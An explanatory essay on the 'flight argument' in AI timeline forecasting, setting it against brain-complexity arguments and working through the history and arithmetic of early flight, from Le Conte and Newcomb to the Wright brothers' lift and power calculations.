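# The argument that engineering can surpass nature without first replicating its complexity

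## The flight argument and the claim about brains it answers

The flight argument is an argument by analogy about artificial intelligence (AI). Aircraft outdo birds in speed, range and load without feathers, muscles or flapping wings. Some writers on AI infer that machines may likewise surpass human brains without copying them. They mostly offer this in reply to the brain-complexity argument, which holds that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is intricate, efficient and poorly understood.

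The dispute is about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI of a stated ability will exist. The entry *AI Timelines* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, mentions forecasts of human-level AI, of AI beating particular benchmarks and of the simulation of a mouse-level intelligence. It distinguishes these from "takeoff speed", the pace of change once human-level AI exists. Careful forecasters give a range of dates with probabilities rather than a single year. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord works through the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer known for expecting AI early. Kokotajlo's forecast gives transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later.

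Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was choosing causes for a philanthropic funder when he defined it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also gave a more detailed version, under which any of three things would count:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
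- AI that could do the jobs making up most of the world's full-time employment, or more than half of its wages, at roughly what people cost.
- AI weapons, surveillance or similar technology advanced enough to drive such a change directly.

All three descriptions concern effects, so a system could meet one of them while lacking consciousness, emotion and many ordinary human abilities. The definition therefore allows for a machine that is nothing like a brain.

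### The two arguments in steps

The brain-complexity argument comes in many versions, but most of them fit one mould:

1. The human brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence.
2. The brain has some property X that matters to how it works. X might be its ability to learn from a few examples, its tiny power consumption, or the chemistry inside its cells.
3. Nobody knows how to give a machine X.
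4. Evolution took a very long time to produce X.
5. So human-level or transformative AI is a long way off.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the pattern of argument that Kokotajlo describes and attacks in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). An older essay in *Skeptic* magazine argued this way, complaining that researchers did not know what to build, much less how to build it, and that neuroscience seemed to be going backwards because the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen over thirty years from between three and ten billion to 100 billion. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar case against the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2011.

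It is a reasonable thing to think. If there is one working example of a device, and it looks more intricate every decade, a long wait seems the natural guess. But the move to step 5 depends on an unstated premise, that a machine would need X too. Steps 1 to 4 give no support to that premise, and it is the one that the flight argument attacks:

1. Birds have many properties that matter to how they fly, among them flapping, feathers, light bones and the ability to soar for hours on moving air.
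2. Evolution took a very long time to produce these properties, and when the first aeroplanes flew, nobody could build most of them and some were still a mystery.
3. Aircraft flew anyway, and later surpassed birds on several measures, without most of those properties.
4. So a property can be vital to an animal, hard to understand and hard to reproduce, and still be unnecessary for a machine that does the same job.
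5. Brains and thinking are enough like birds and flying for the lesson to carry over.
6. So AI may surpass brains without copying them, and the intricacy of the brain is little reason to expect a long wait.

Step 3 is a historical claim. Step 5 is the analogy itself, and it draws most of the serious objections. To support it, the Cambridge computer scientist Soumya Banerjee, in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), cites AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples of strong performance without human-like reasoning. These programs are good evidence that some mental jobs don't require a human way of thinking. They are weaker evidence about the whole range of what brains do, since each was built for one job.

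### What a wing has to do besides fly

Step 4 is easier to accept if we have some idea why an animal's organ would be more complicated than its best-known job requires. A bird's wing holds the bird up and drives it forward, and an engineer who wanted only that could leave out most of what is in the wing.

A bird's wing has to grow from a small bud on an embryo, without a factory or any scaffolding that it doesn't also grow. It has to heal, because a cut or an infection could otherwise kill the bird, so it contains clotting blood and immune cells. Its feathers wear out, and the bird sheds them and grows new ones. A network of vessels carries oxygen and sugar to living cells that would die within hours without them. The wing also folds away on the ground, keeps the bird warm and may help to shelter eggs or impress a mate. Its bones are the remodelled front leg bones of a walking ancestor, since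 evolution alters existing bodies. Because birds reproduce, each of the wing's ordinary body cells also carries the instructions for making a whole bird.

A Boeing's wing does not have to grow, repair itself or produce another wing, because workers build wings in one place, mechanics repair them in another, and pumps bring the fuel. A bird would die without its complexity, but much of that complexity keeps the bird alive, and a smaller part is for flying.

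How much simpler the problem of flight is than the bird itself is open to question. Feathers help a bird fly, and a list of its bones and muscles wouldn't capture how skillfully it corrects its balance in gusts. But the argument requires only that an organ's complexity and the difficulty of its main job are different quantities, and that one can be large without the other being large.

The same reasoning applies to neurons, the signalling cells of the brain. A neuron that has just fired needs about a millisecond to recover, while it moves millions of potassium ions through its membrane. Someone who knew of no other computing element might guess that a millisecond is simply what such elements need. Transistors, the switches in computer chips, can operate at 800 gigahertz, roughly eight hundred million times as fast, according to *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, a page of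 the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The explanation there has the same form as the one for wings. A neuron must also be a cell, made of a cell's internal parts and fed by blood, whereas a transistor has only to switch. (The figure is for very fast individual transistors. Ordinary processors run at a few gigahertz, which still leaves a gap of a few million.)

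Fast switching is not the same as thinking, so the comparison shows only that one biological limit does not apply to machines. Nobody knows how much of the brain's complexity is needed for thinking and how much serves upkeep, growth and saving resources. Kokotajlo gives five reasons why a brain would look complex even if a simple design could match it, including the extra food a larger brain would need. These are reasons to expect some surplus complexity, but they don't show how much.

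### Three claims that people run together

In conversation, people tend to combine three separate claims when they make the flight argument: that planes don't flap their wings, that we can therefore ignore the brain when building AI, and that AI is therefore coming soon.

1. The no-copying claim: a machine can do the job without copying the animal.
2. The weak-clue claim: the animal's complexity says little about how hard the job is.
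3. The soon claim: the machine will therefore arrive soon.

The no-copying claim is the best supported, and people make it without reference to dates. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that living things carry out the computations behind adaptive behaviour using whatever they have, whether a nervous system or a single cell, so a machine need not resemble a human brain to be adaptive. This is a claim about what an adaptive machine must be like, and it would be equally true if nobody built one for five hundred years.

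A fixed wing would have held up a well-made glider in 1500 just as it did in 1900, so the claim that engineers need not copy nature was true of flight throughout those four centuries. Powered aeroplanes arrived only at the end of that period, so no one could have used the claim to predict when they would arrive.

The weak-clue claim takes a little more care, because it *is* about evidence. Kokotajlo's version is that if a simple neural network ten times the size of his brain were enough for transformative AI, his brain would still look the way it does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows. Let "easy" mean that some simple route to transformative AI exists, and "hard" that none does. Then:

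new odds of easy = old odds of easy × (chance of an intricate brain if easy ÷ chance of an intricate brain if hard)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 3, a 25 percent chance, that a simple route exists. If there is none, an intricate brain is close to certain. If there is one, and evolution makes organs intricate anyway, an intricate brain is still very likely, say 95 percent. Given that the brain is intricate, the odds become 0.95 to 3, or about 24 percent. Someone else with the same starting odds might think that a simple route would probably have left us with a simple brain, and put the chance of an intricate one at only 20 percent. Their odds would fall to 0.2 to 3, or about 6 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is almost entirely about how surprising an intricate brain would be if a simple design also worked. The example of the wing is a reason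 to think it would not be very surprising.

The flight argument removes a reason to think that AI is far off, but it doesn't give a reason to think that AI is near. A person persuaded by it should therefore think AI is roughly as likely to arrive soon as they did before. Someone who expected a long wait for other reasons still expects one.

The claim that AI will arrive soon needs separate support, and Kokotajlo bases it on a key variable, a measurable quantity that he says determines when a machine becomes possible. For flight he proposes engine power per kilogram, and for AI the size of a neural network and the length of its training. The amount of training is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and columns, takes about two billion FLOP, and training consists mostly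 of such multiplications.) A forecaster can plot the key variable's growth and estimate when it will pass some threshold. The forecast depends on choosing the right variable and threshold, and on the assumption that whatever else is missing will turn up quickly. Kokotajlo admits in a footnote that he never explained what "key variable" means, and he calls the precedent of flight weak evidence for his timeline. He is confident, though, that an objector must show both that a brain property is needed and that it won't be obtained soon.

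Nuclear fusion is a useful contrast. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity, but reactor designers use magnetic fields to hold it or lasers to crush it instead. Physicists have known since the 1950s that the key variables are temperature, density and how long the fuel stays confined. Yet some seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks draws a similar warning from aviation. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes improved enormously after 1903, but no further improvement would have taken one to the Moon, because that took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks thinks present AI designs could improve for a hundred years without reaching human level. The comparison doesn't establish that, just as birds and planes don't establish the opposite, but it is consistent with the no-copying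 claim, since rockets don't copy birds either.

Karnofsky treated whether AI must replicate the brain and when it will arrive as separate questions. In 2016 he thought that there were many paths to transformative AI and that not all of them required replicating most of the brain's functions. On timing, he committed only to a probability of at least 10 percent within twenty years, and he called the whole question very uncertain.

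### Surpassing a bird at what?

"Surpass" means nothing until someone names a measure. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that compared engineers with evolution in order to inform expectations about AI, worked out the energy efficiency of several animals and aircraft in two ways. One multiplies the flyer's weight by the distance it covers and divides by the energy it uses. The other ignores weight and asks only how far the flyer gets on a given amount of energy. Some of its middle estimates are these:

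| Flyer | Weight × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |

On the weight-adjusted measure, the 747 scores about three times as high as the butterfly, but the albatross beats the 747 by a slightly larger factor. On plain distance, the 747 loses to both by very large margins, mainly because of its weight, which the figures imply is about 300 tonnes, compared with nine kilograms for the albatross and less than a gram for the butterfly. The Wright Flyer, which is supposed to have settled the matter, was about one-fiftieth as efficient as the albatross on the weight-adjusted measure. In 2022 AI Impacts added a solar-powered aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr S, which scored far above the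 albatross, but its score leaves out the sunlight it collects in flight, so the comparison isn't like for like.

Nature also keeps a lead on measures other than energy. *Biological Engineering* (2025) points out that fixed-wing aircraft are still poor at hovering and manoeuvring compared with animals, and small machines that copy flapping flight now offer better precision and energy efficiency. So when a job calls for something animals do well, engineers sometimes copy a feature that earlier engineers left out.

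Aircraft surpassed birds in speed and load, which were what people wanted to pay for. They used much more energy than birds, but petroleum could supply it. The claim that "AI will surpass the brain" also needs a specified measure. It could mean winning at Go, doing most paid work at a competitive price, or learning a new skill from as little practice as a child needs, and a machine might manage the first decades before the last. Since transformative AI is defined by its effects, only measures that bear on those effects matter to a forecast of it. A machine that learns inefficiently might still qualify, just as an aeroplane can cross the Atlantic despite using fuel inefficiently.

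The two main replies to the flight argument both challenge its analogy. The first is that flight follows a few well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence, which Banerjee ties to goals, values and contexts, has no such simple physics. The second is that anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but terms like "human-level AI" are so vague that, as Ord concedes, people might be unable to say in which year a machine reached that level. The cases that follow test both replies, starting with a Victorian scientist who studied birds and concluded that no flying machine could work.

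## Le Conte's case from birds that flying machines were impossible

Joseph Le Conte was a geologist at the University of California who also wrote about evolution. In 1888 he published, in Popular Science Monthly, what he took to be a proof that no heavier-than-air machine could lift a person and fly. He took his main evidence from birds, and the proof went roughly like this:

1. If an animal grows without changing shape, its strength grows as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. Large animals therefore find flight harder than small ones.
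2. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, so that is about the limit for animals.
3. Animals are more efficient than any machine, so the limit for machines can't be higher.
4. A flying machine, with its engineer aboard, must weigh at least three hundred pounds.
5. So it cannot fly.

This argument is better than its reputation suggests. Step 1 is correct, and so is step 2 for living birds, since the heaviest flyers, such as large bustards, reach roughly forty pounds. Step 4 was reasonable too, because a grown man already accounts for half of the three hundred pounds. Le Conte's mistake was to conclude that no machine that heavy could fly because no animal that heavy does.

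Even Le Conte's weight limit for flying animals is doubtful. In the 1970s palaeontologists described *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile that many estimates now put above four hundred pounds. But his proof was already flawed without this fossil evidence, because it left out speed.

### Working the square-cube law

The astronomer Simon Newcomb gave the clearest illustration of step 1 in an October 1903 article for the *Independent*, a magazine. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper piece, reprints the example. An inventor builds a flying machine small enough to fit in a match-case, and it can carry one button. He then builds another on the same plan, with every part doubled in length, breadth and thickness. The new machine weighs eight times as much, but its wings have only four times the area. Newcomb reasoned that it might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four.

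Newcomb gave no weight for the machine itself. Suppose it weighs half as much as a button, so its wings hold up one and a half buttons in all. The table continues his enlargements, with every weight measured in buttons. The last two columns drop his assumption that the speed stays the same.

| Length of machine | Weight of machine | Total lift, same speed | Load it can carry, same speed | Speed that keeps lift in step with weight | Load it can carry at that speed |
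|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 27 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | cannot take off | 2 | 64 |

At a constant speed, Newcomb is right. The machine three times as long as the original can barely lift itself, and the one four times as long can't leave the ground. But lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine four times as long has to fly only twice as fast for its lift to increase by the same factor as its weight.

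By the same calculation, using Le Conte's own figures, a three-hundred-pound machine with the proportions of a fifty-pound bird would be about 1.8 times as long and have 3.3 times the wing area. It would have to fly about 35 percent faster to stay up. If the bird flies at forty miles an hour, the machine would have to fly at fifty-four.

Flying faster takes more power. The power a flyer needs is the forward push multiplied by its speed, so the three-hundred-pound flyer needs about eight times the bird's power for six times the weight. If muscle power grew only as the square of length, a giant bird of that weight would have 3.3 times the smaller bird's power and could not fly. Le Conte therefore had a fair explanation of why there are no three-hundred-pound birds, but an engineer doesn't have to use a bird's muscles. Whether a machine can fly depends on the power-to-weight ratio, which is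 the power that an engine or muscle delivers divided by its weight.

Engines light enough for flight were at least in prospect. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine and boiler that together weighed thirteen pounds and, by calculation, gave a little more than one horsepower. If air resistance on a three-hundred-pound machine is a tenth of its weight, or thirty pounds, then flying at fifty-four miles an hour (about eighty feet a second) takes 2,400 foot-pounds of work a second, or about 4.4 horsepower. Engines of that kind with enough power would weigh just over fifty pounds. This estimate leaves out the fuel and water, which are heavy, and the power that any propeller wastes, so it isn't a design for an aeroplane. But these figures make it hard to conclude that a flying machine was "physically impossible."

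Step 3 of the proof also uses the word "efficient" ambiguously. An animal may get more work out of a pound of food than a steam engine gets out of a pound of coal, which affects how far it can travel. But whether an animal or machine can take off depends on how much power each pound of its muscle or engine produces, and an engine can waste most of its fuel and still produce a lot of power for its weight. The Wright Flyer flew despite being far less energy-efficient than an albatross.

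### Le Conte's retraction

Le Conte withdrew his proof in 1894, in the same magazine. Experiments by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had changed his mind. Langley had moved flat, tilted plates through the air and measured the power needed to hold them up. He found that the faster a plate moved, the less power it took, and that one horsepower could hold up more than two hundred pounds at about sixty feet a second.

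One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds a second, so at sixty feet a second it gives a push of about nine pounds, which was enough to hold up two hundred pounds. The air presses on a tilted plate mostly upward and a little backward, and a faster plate can lie flatter, which reduces the backward part. If the speed doubles, the tilt and the backward push can both drop to about a quarter. The power needed, which is push times speed, then falls by half.

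Langley's result was for bare plates, but an aeroplane also has wires and struts. *The Plane in the Air*, an aviation text from the Wrights' time, notes that their resistance grows with the square of the speed, and that the Wrights and other flyers found that going faster soon stops saving power. So nobody could fly on almost no power by going fast enough. But Le Conte had claimed that flight was impossible, and refuting him required only a practical speed at which an engine could supply the power.

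Le Conte also explained why birds had misled him. A bird's wings have to both hold it up and drive it forward, because it has only two pairs of limbs and needs the other pair for standing and walking. A machine can use a fixed wing for lift and a separate propeller for thrust. The fixed wing needs no joints or muscles, and the propeller can turn continuously, which no limb can do without twisting its blood vessels and nerves.

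This is a good explanation of what went wrong, I think the best in the episode, but it shows that birds are a poor guide to the limit without showing where the limit is. Le Conte still saw difficulties in taking off, landing, and keeping steady in the air. A machine that depends on speed must reach that speed before it can rise, and must lose it safely afterwards. Another nine years passed before an aeroplane carried anyone.

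### Newcomb's objections

Unlike Le Conte, Newcomb had not changed his mind. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he had already argued from the square-cube law that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. He thought a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Like Le Conte, he used animals as evidence. He wrote that the most numerous flyers are small insects and that the largest is the condor, which reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal.

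Newcomb thought that a flying machine able to carry one man would need a new metal or a new force. The metal would have to be so stiff and light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, which is close to his limit, but even now no metal is stiff enough. Newcomb required the metal itself to be stiff, although builders can get stiffness from a structure. Cloth stretched over a wooden frame and braced with wires is stiff even though none of its parts is stiff alone.

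In the same article, Newcomb wrote that the wing size needed for a given weight depends on speed, but he did not let the larger of his two machines fly faster when he compared them. By October 1903 he had considered greater speed and rejected it because he saw no safe way to stop. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined a man flying at several hundred feet a second and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" Newcomb argued that the man would fall if he slowed down. Tilting the wing more steeply would increase the resistance, and once he stopped he would drop as a dead weight.

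A pilot can land without stopping in the air. He glides down, tilts the wing up close to the ground so that it still carries the machine as it slows, and touches down while still moving. Large birds land in a similar way. The speed Newcomb assumed was also far too high, since the three-hundred-pound machine above needs about eighty feet a second. But he had found a real difficulty, which Le Conte also recognised, and landing too fast still wrecks aircraft.

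Newcomb's objection about engine failure was weaker. He wrote that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes, whereas a flying machine would fall like a wounded bird. He overlooked gliding, which birds do all the time.

Newcomb's claim was narrower than Le Conte's. According to Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, published after aeroplanes had become common, he held that no combination of *known* substances, machines and forces could make a practicable long-distance flying machine. In a 1903 sentence quoted in the collection Today in Science History, he wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. So he was wrong about which discoveries were missing, but he didn't think flight would always be impossible.

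Newcomb also made a point that still holds after the Wrights' success. People often told him that science had produced so many wonders that nothing was impossible. He replied that this doesn't follow for a wonder that people have long sought and never found. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with compass and straightedge, then proved that it was impossible. Anyone who uses the aeroplane to show that experts' doubts are worthless is making the mistake Newcomb described.

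His reputation gave his conclusion more force than his arguments could. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how the public received the Wrights, Americans dismissed the first reports of their flights partly because scientists like Newcomb had already argued that such flights were impossible.

### Evolution as a clock

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River and sixty-nine days before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It used birds to estimate how long developing a flying machine would take. In the passage quoted in *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), on the Experimental Aircraft Association's website, the editorial supposes that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand.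 Mathematicians and mechanics, working together continuously, might then build a flying machine in one million to ten million years.

The tone is mocking, and the writer probably didn't mean the figures as a serious forecast, but people use the same reasoning in earnest about other machines. It starts with a guess at how long evolution took and multiplies that by a thousand for engineers. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* gives the case for the multiplier, which is that engineers had less suitable materials than nature and were trying to do the work in far less time.

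The time given for birds to evolve flight and the multiplier applied to it are both wrong. Birds took millions of years to evolve flight, not thousands, and correcting that figure alone makes the prediction worse. If they took ten million, the same multiplier would put the first aeroplane ten billion years away.

The multiplier is the more basic mistake. Evolution works by small inherited changes, and every intermediate animal has to survive and breed. It can't discard a bad design and start over, or borrow an engine from another trade. An engineer can do both, and can test many wings in a few weeks. The time evolution took therefore depends on how it searches as well as on how hard the problem is, but the editorial treated it as a measure of difficulty alone. The brain-complexity argument makes the same inference about the brain.

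### The bird as a target

*Flying*, a letter in Scientific American of 28 May 1853 signed only "A Subscriber", had already proposed using birds as a benchmark for flying machines. The writer asked naturalists to measure the strength that birds use in flying and compare it with their weight. Engineers could then calculate the power and weight of any proposed flying ship and compare its ratio with a bird's. The writer thought that a machine with a lower ratio must fail, and that there was hope only for one that equalled or beat the bird's.

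The Subscriber was skeptical and expected the test to end many "baseless projects". But it gave builders a number to aim at, unlike Le Conte's fifty-pound limit, which was a reason to stop. The editor sensibly proposed also testing how long the power would last, since a bird runs on its food and a machine would need an equivalent supply. This matters for the thirteen-pound steam engine, because that weight left out its water and fuel.

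The letter goes too far in treating the bird's ratio as a minimum for every machine. No such minimum exists, because the power a flyer needs also depends on its wings and speed. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft called the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel. Aircraft and pilot together weighed a little over two hundred pounds, four times Le Conte's limit for anything that flies, and muscle supplied all the power. Allen's legs produced a fraction of one horsepower, much less per pound than a large bird needs. This was enough because the aircraft had a wingspan of almost a hundred feet and flew at only about a dozen miles an hour.

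A flying bird proves that flight is possible at its weight and with its power. The lack of three-hundred-pound birds is much weaker evidence that heavier flight is impossible, because evolution had to work with muscle and bone, with bodies that could grow from an egg, and with only one pair of limbs to spare for wings. To infer a limit on machines from the heaviest bird, Le Conte needed to show that those restrictions made no difference. He had only his claim that animals are more efficient than machines, and he later recognized that the restriction on limbs had made a large difference.

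Sometimes the best that evolved is close to the best that physics allows. The rod cells of the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest amount of light that any eye or camera could detect. But biologists know that this is a limit because physicists worked out independently that light comes in photons. Nobody could have learned it by noticing that no animal has a more sensitive eye.

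## What the Wright brothers took from birds and what they left out

Le Conte concluded in 1894 that birds had misled him because a bird must hold itself up and drive itself forward with the same pair of limbs. George Cayley had separated those two jobs in 1809. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, researchers before Cayley built machines with flapping wings because they thought one mechanism had to do both.

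Cayley explained the separation of lift from propulsion in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) by describing a large bird skimming along with its wings held still. The air presses on the wing at right angles to its surface so, as with Langley's tilted plates, the push is mostly upward and a little backward. The upward part equals the bird's weight, and the backward part equals the weight times the tangent of the angle of tilt. For a machine that weighs 200 pounds with its pilot and has its wing tilted at six degrees, the backward push is about 21 pounds. Anything that pushes the machine forward with that much force, at the right speed, will keep it up. Cayley thought the whole problem was to drive a surface against the air with enough power for it to carry its load.

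Cayley still used birds for measurements. A rook has about a square foot of wing for each pound of its weight and skims at about 35 feet a second, so he gave his machine, which was to weigh 200 pounds with its pilot, 200 square feet of wing and the same speed. He thought only the engine was missing, and it had to produce more power for its weight than muscle does. By his estimate, a one-horsepower steam engine with coal and water for an hour would weigh about 163 pounds. But 21 pounds of push at 35 feet a second takes 1.3 horsepower, so the engine would have weighed more than the 200 pounds he had allowed for the machine and pilot. He also left out the air resistance of the pilot and the frame.

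In the conclusion to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), the engineer Octave Chanute estimated how much a designer gains by giving up flapping. He thought one horsepower could hold up about 100 pounds with either flapping or fixed wings. But the strain on a flapping wing reverses at every beat, so a flapping machine needs a heavier frame. Chanute thought the frame and pilot would take up three-quarters of a flapping machine's weight, but only half of a fixed-wing machine's. A flapping machine would then need an engine weighing no more than 25 pounds per horsepower, while a fixed-wing machine could use one weighing 50. Chanute admitted that these were guesses, but they show why copying the bird more closely would have made the engine harder to build.

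### Balance, buzzards and a cardboard box

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, took up flight in 1899 and treated it mainly as a problem of balance. Their best example was Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who balanced his gliders by shifting his body. He had made some 2,000 glides when a gust upset his glider and killed him in 1896. In a letter to Chanute, Wilbur Wright (1900) calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, far too little practice. Wilbur thought flying needed skill more than machinery, and that people could "more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge" than build anything as perfect as a bird's body.

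The brothers also gave an engineering reason for abandoning Lilienthal's method in *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright, 2008), a Project Gutenberg reissue of their accounts. The disturbing force of a gust grows with the size of the wing and the strength of the wind, but the pilot's weight stays the same. If the pilot instead twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle and lifts more, the correcting force grows in step with the disturbing force. The Wrights joined two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires, and left out some of the bracing so that the whole structure could twist like a long cardboard box.

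The origin of this idea is disputed. Wilbur told Chanute in the same letter that a buzzard tipped by a gust recovers by twisting its wing tips in opposite directions, and that his own machine used that principle. Orville recalled that a book about birds had aroused their interest in 1899, and that they saw nothing in a bird that people couldn't build on a larger scale, according to an excerpt in Wright, *How We Made the First Flight*. Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) says that notes and inspiration from bird flight were integral to the achievement.

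Late in life, Orville gave birds much less credit. *Orville Wright Quotes*, an unsourced Wise Quotes collection, attributes to him the remark that learning flight from a bird was like learning magic from a magician, because you notice how it's done only once you know the trick. The remark comes from a 1941 letter, in which he also said he couldn't think of anything the brothers had first learned by watching birds. According to a popular story, Wilbur discovered the twist in 1899 while handling an empty box for a bicycle inner tube.

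Wilbur's letter is good evidence that he had seen buzzards twist their wings by May 1900, but he had already flown a kite with twisting wings the summer before. So we can't tell from the letter whether he saw the buzzards do it before he thought of it himself. Orville's memory is consistent with the letter, but he was writing four decades later. Either way, watching birds at least gave Wilbur confidence that a flyer could balance by changing the shape of its wings.

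Earlier designers had often set the wings in a shallow V, which tends to level a machine automatically in calm air. In his notebook *Observations on Soaring*, from about September 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote that the V makes side gusts more disturbing, and that buzzards, which hold their wings that way, have more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. The brothers arched their own wings slightly downward and gave up on a machine that would right itself, relying on the pilot to correct it constantly, as a bird does.

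In 1901, the Wright brothers found that when the pilot twisted the wings, the wing with the steeper angle sometimes sank instead of rising. The steeper angle also increased that wing's air resistance, so it slowed down and lost more lift than it had gained. A fixed upright fin at the back made this worse. The brothers solved the problem with a movable upright rudder that worked together with the twist. They could not have copied the rudder from birds, because no bird has an upright tail fin.

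### Why the 1901 glider lifted a third of what it should have

To decide how big to make a wing, the Wrights used a formula that NASA explains on a page about their designs:

L = k × V² × A × c

- L is the lift, in pounds.
- k is Smeaton's coefficient, the push in pounds of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot that faces it squarely.
- V is the speed of the wing through the air, in miles an hour.
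- A is the area of the wing, in square feet.
- c is the lift coefficient, the wing's lift as a fraction of the push on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the shape of the wing and how steeply it meets the air.

Engineers now write L = ½ × ρ × V² × A × C, where ρ is the density of the air and C is a lift coefficient on a slightly different scale. The older version leaves out density, so its coefficient k has to change with altitude. This didn't matter to the Wrights, who were flying a few feet above a beach.

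The accepted value of k was 0.005, and Lilienthal's table gave c as 0.545 at an angle of three degrees. The Wrights' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. In a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the formula predicts 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds of lift, just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. In practice, that wind couldn't hold up even the empty 100-pound glider.

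Wilbur traced the shortfall mainly to three errors. The brothers' wind gauge read almost 15 percent too high, so a reading of 17 miles an hour meant a wind of about 14.8. The value of k was also too high, and they eventually settled on 0.0033, close to the modern figure of 0.00326. And their first laboratory tests put c at 0.36, about two-thirds of Lilienthal's value. With these corrections the formula gives 0.0033 × 14.8² × 308 × 0.36, or about 80 pounds, a third of the original prediction. Wilbur had estimated from the trials that the glider lifted "scarcely one-third" of what he had calculated.

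To find better values of c, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it from September to December 1901. Their balance compared a model's lift with the force of the same wind on flat plates. Because k affected both forces equally, they could measure c without knowing k. They tabulated nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in 2.5-degree steps.

The Wrights doubted one of their results, that the wind pushed harder on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, because all earlier tables showed the opposite. To check it, they fixed two plates to a weather vane, 80 degrees apart, so that each would meet the wind at 40 degrees if the vane pointed straight into it. If their table was right, the slightest turn would make the wind push harder on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further, until the plates met the wind at about 30 and 50 degrees. When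 they tested it, the vane turned to those angles.

The tests also partly vindicated Lilienthal. According to NASA, his figures were correct for his own short wings with rounded outlines but didn't apply to the Wrights' long, thin, rectangular ones. The brothers had assumed that measurements of one wing would hold for all wings.

In September and October 1902, the Wright brothers made nearly a thousand glides in a machine based on their new tables, some of more than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. An assistant who had watched the machine hang in the air thought it needed only a coat of feathers to make it light enough to stay up indefinitely.

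### The power the 1903 Flyer needed

The brothers expected to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but found only rules of thumb. So they treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, which let them use their lift tables, and argued about it for several months. By their figures, their propellers turned 66 percent of the engine's power into thrust, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's.

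The Wrights couldn't buy a suitable engine, so they built one with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running in six weeks. They wanted eight horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. Theirs produced sixteen for a few seconds and twelve after a minute, and Orville later said that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much.

The power the Flyer needed for level flight follows from its weight, speed, drag (the total backward force of the air) and propellers:

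1. With its pilot it weighed about 750 pounds, all of which the wings had to lift.
2. It flew through the air at a little over 45 feet a second, or 31 miles an hour in the telegram that Orville sent home, as Today in Science History reproduces it.
3. The 1901 glider had 35 pounds of drag at 33 miles an hour, about a seventh of its loaded weight. The Flyer had better wings, so suppose its drag was an eighth, or 94 pounds. This is the least certain figure.
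4. Pushing against 94 pounds at 45 feet a second takes 4,230 foot-pounds a second, or 7.7 horsepower.
5. Propellers that are 66 percent efficient must receive 11.7 horsepower to deliver this.
6. The chains that drove them lost about 5 percent, so the engine had to supply 12.3 horsepower.

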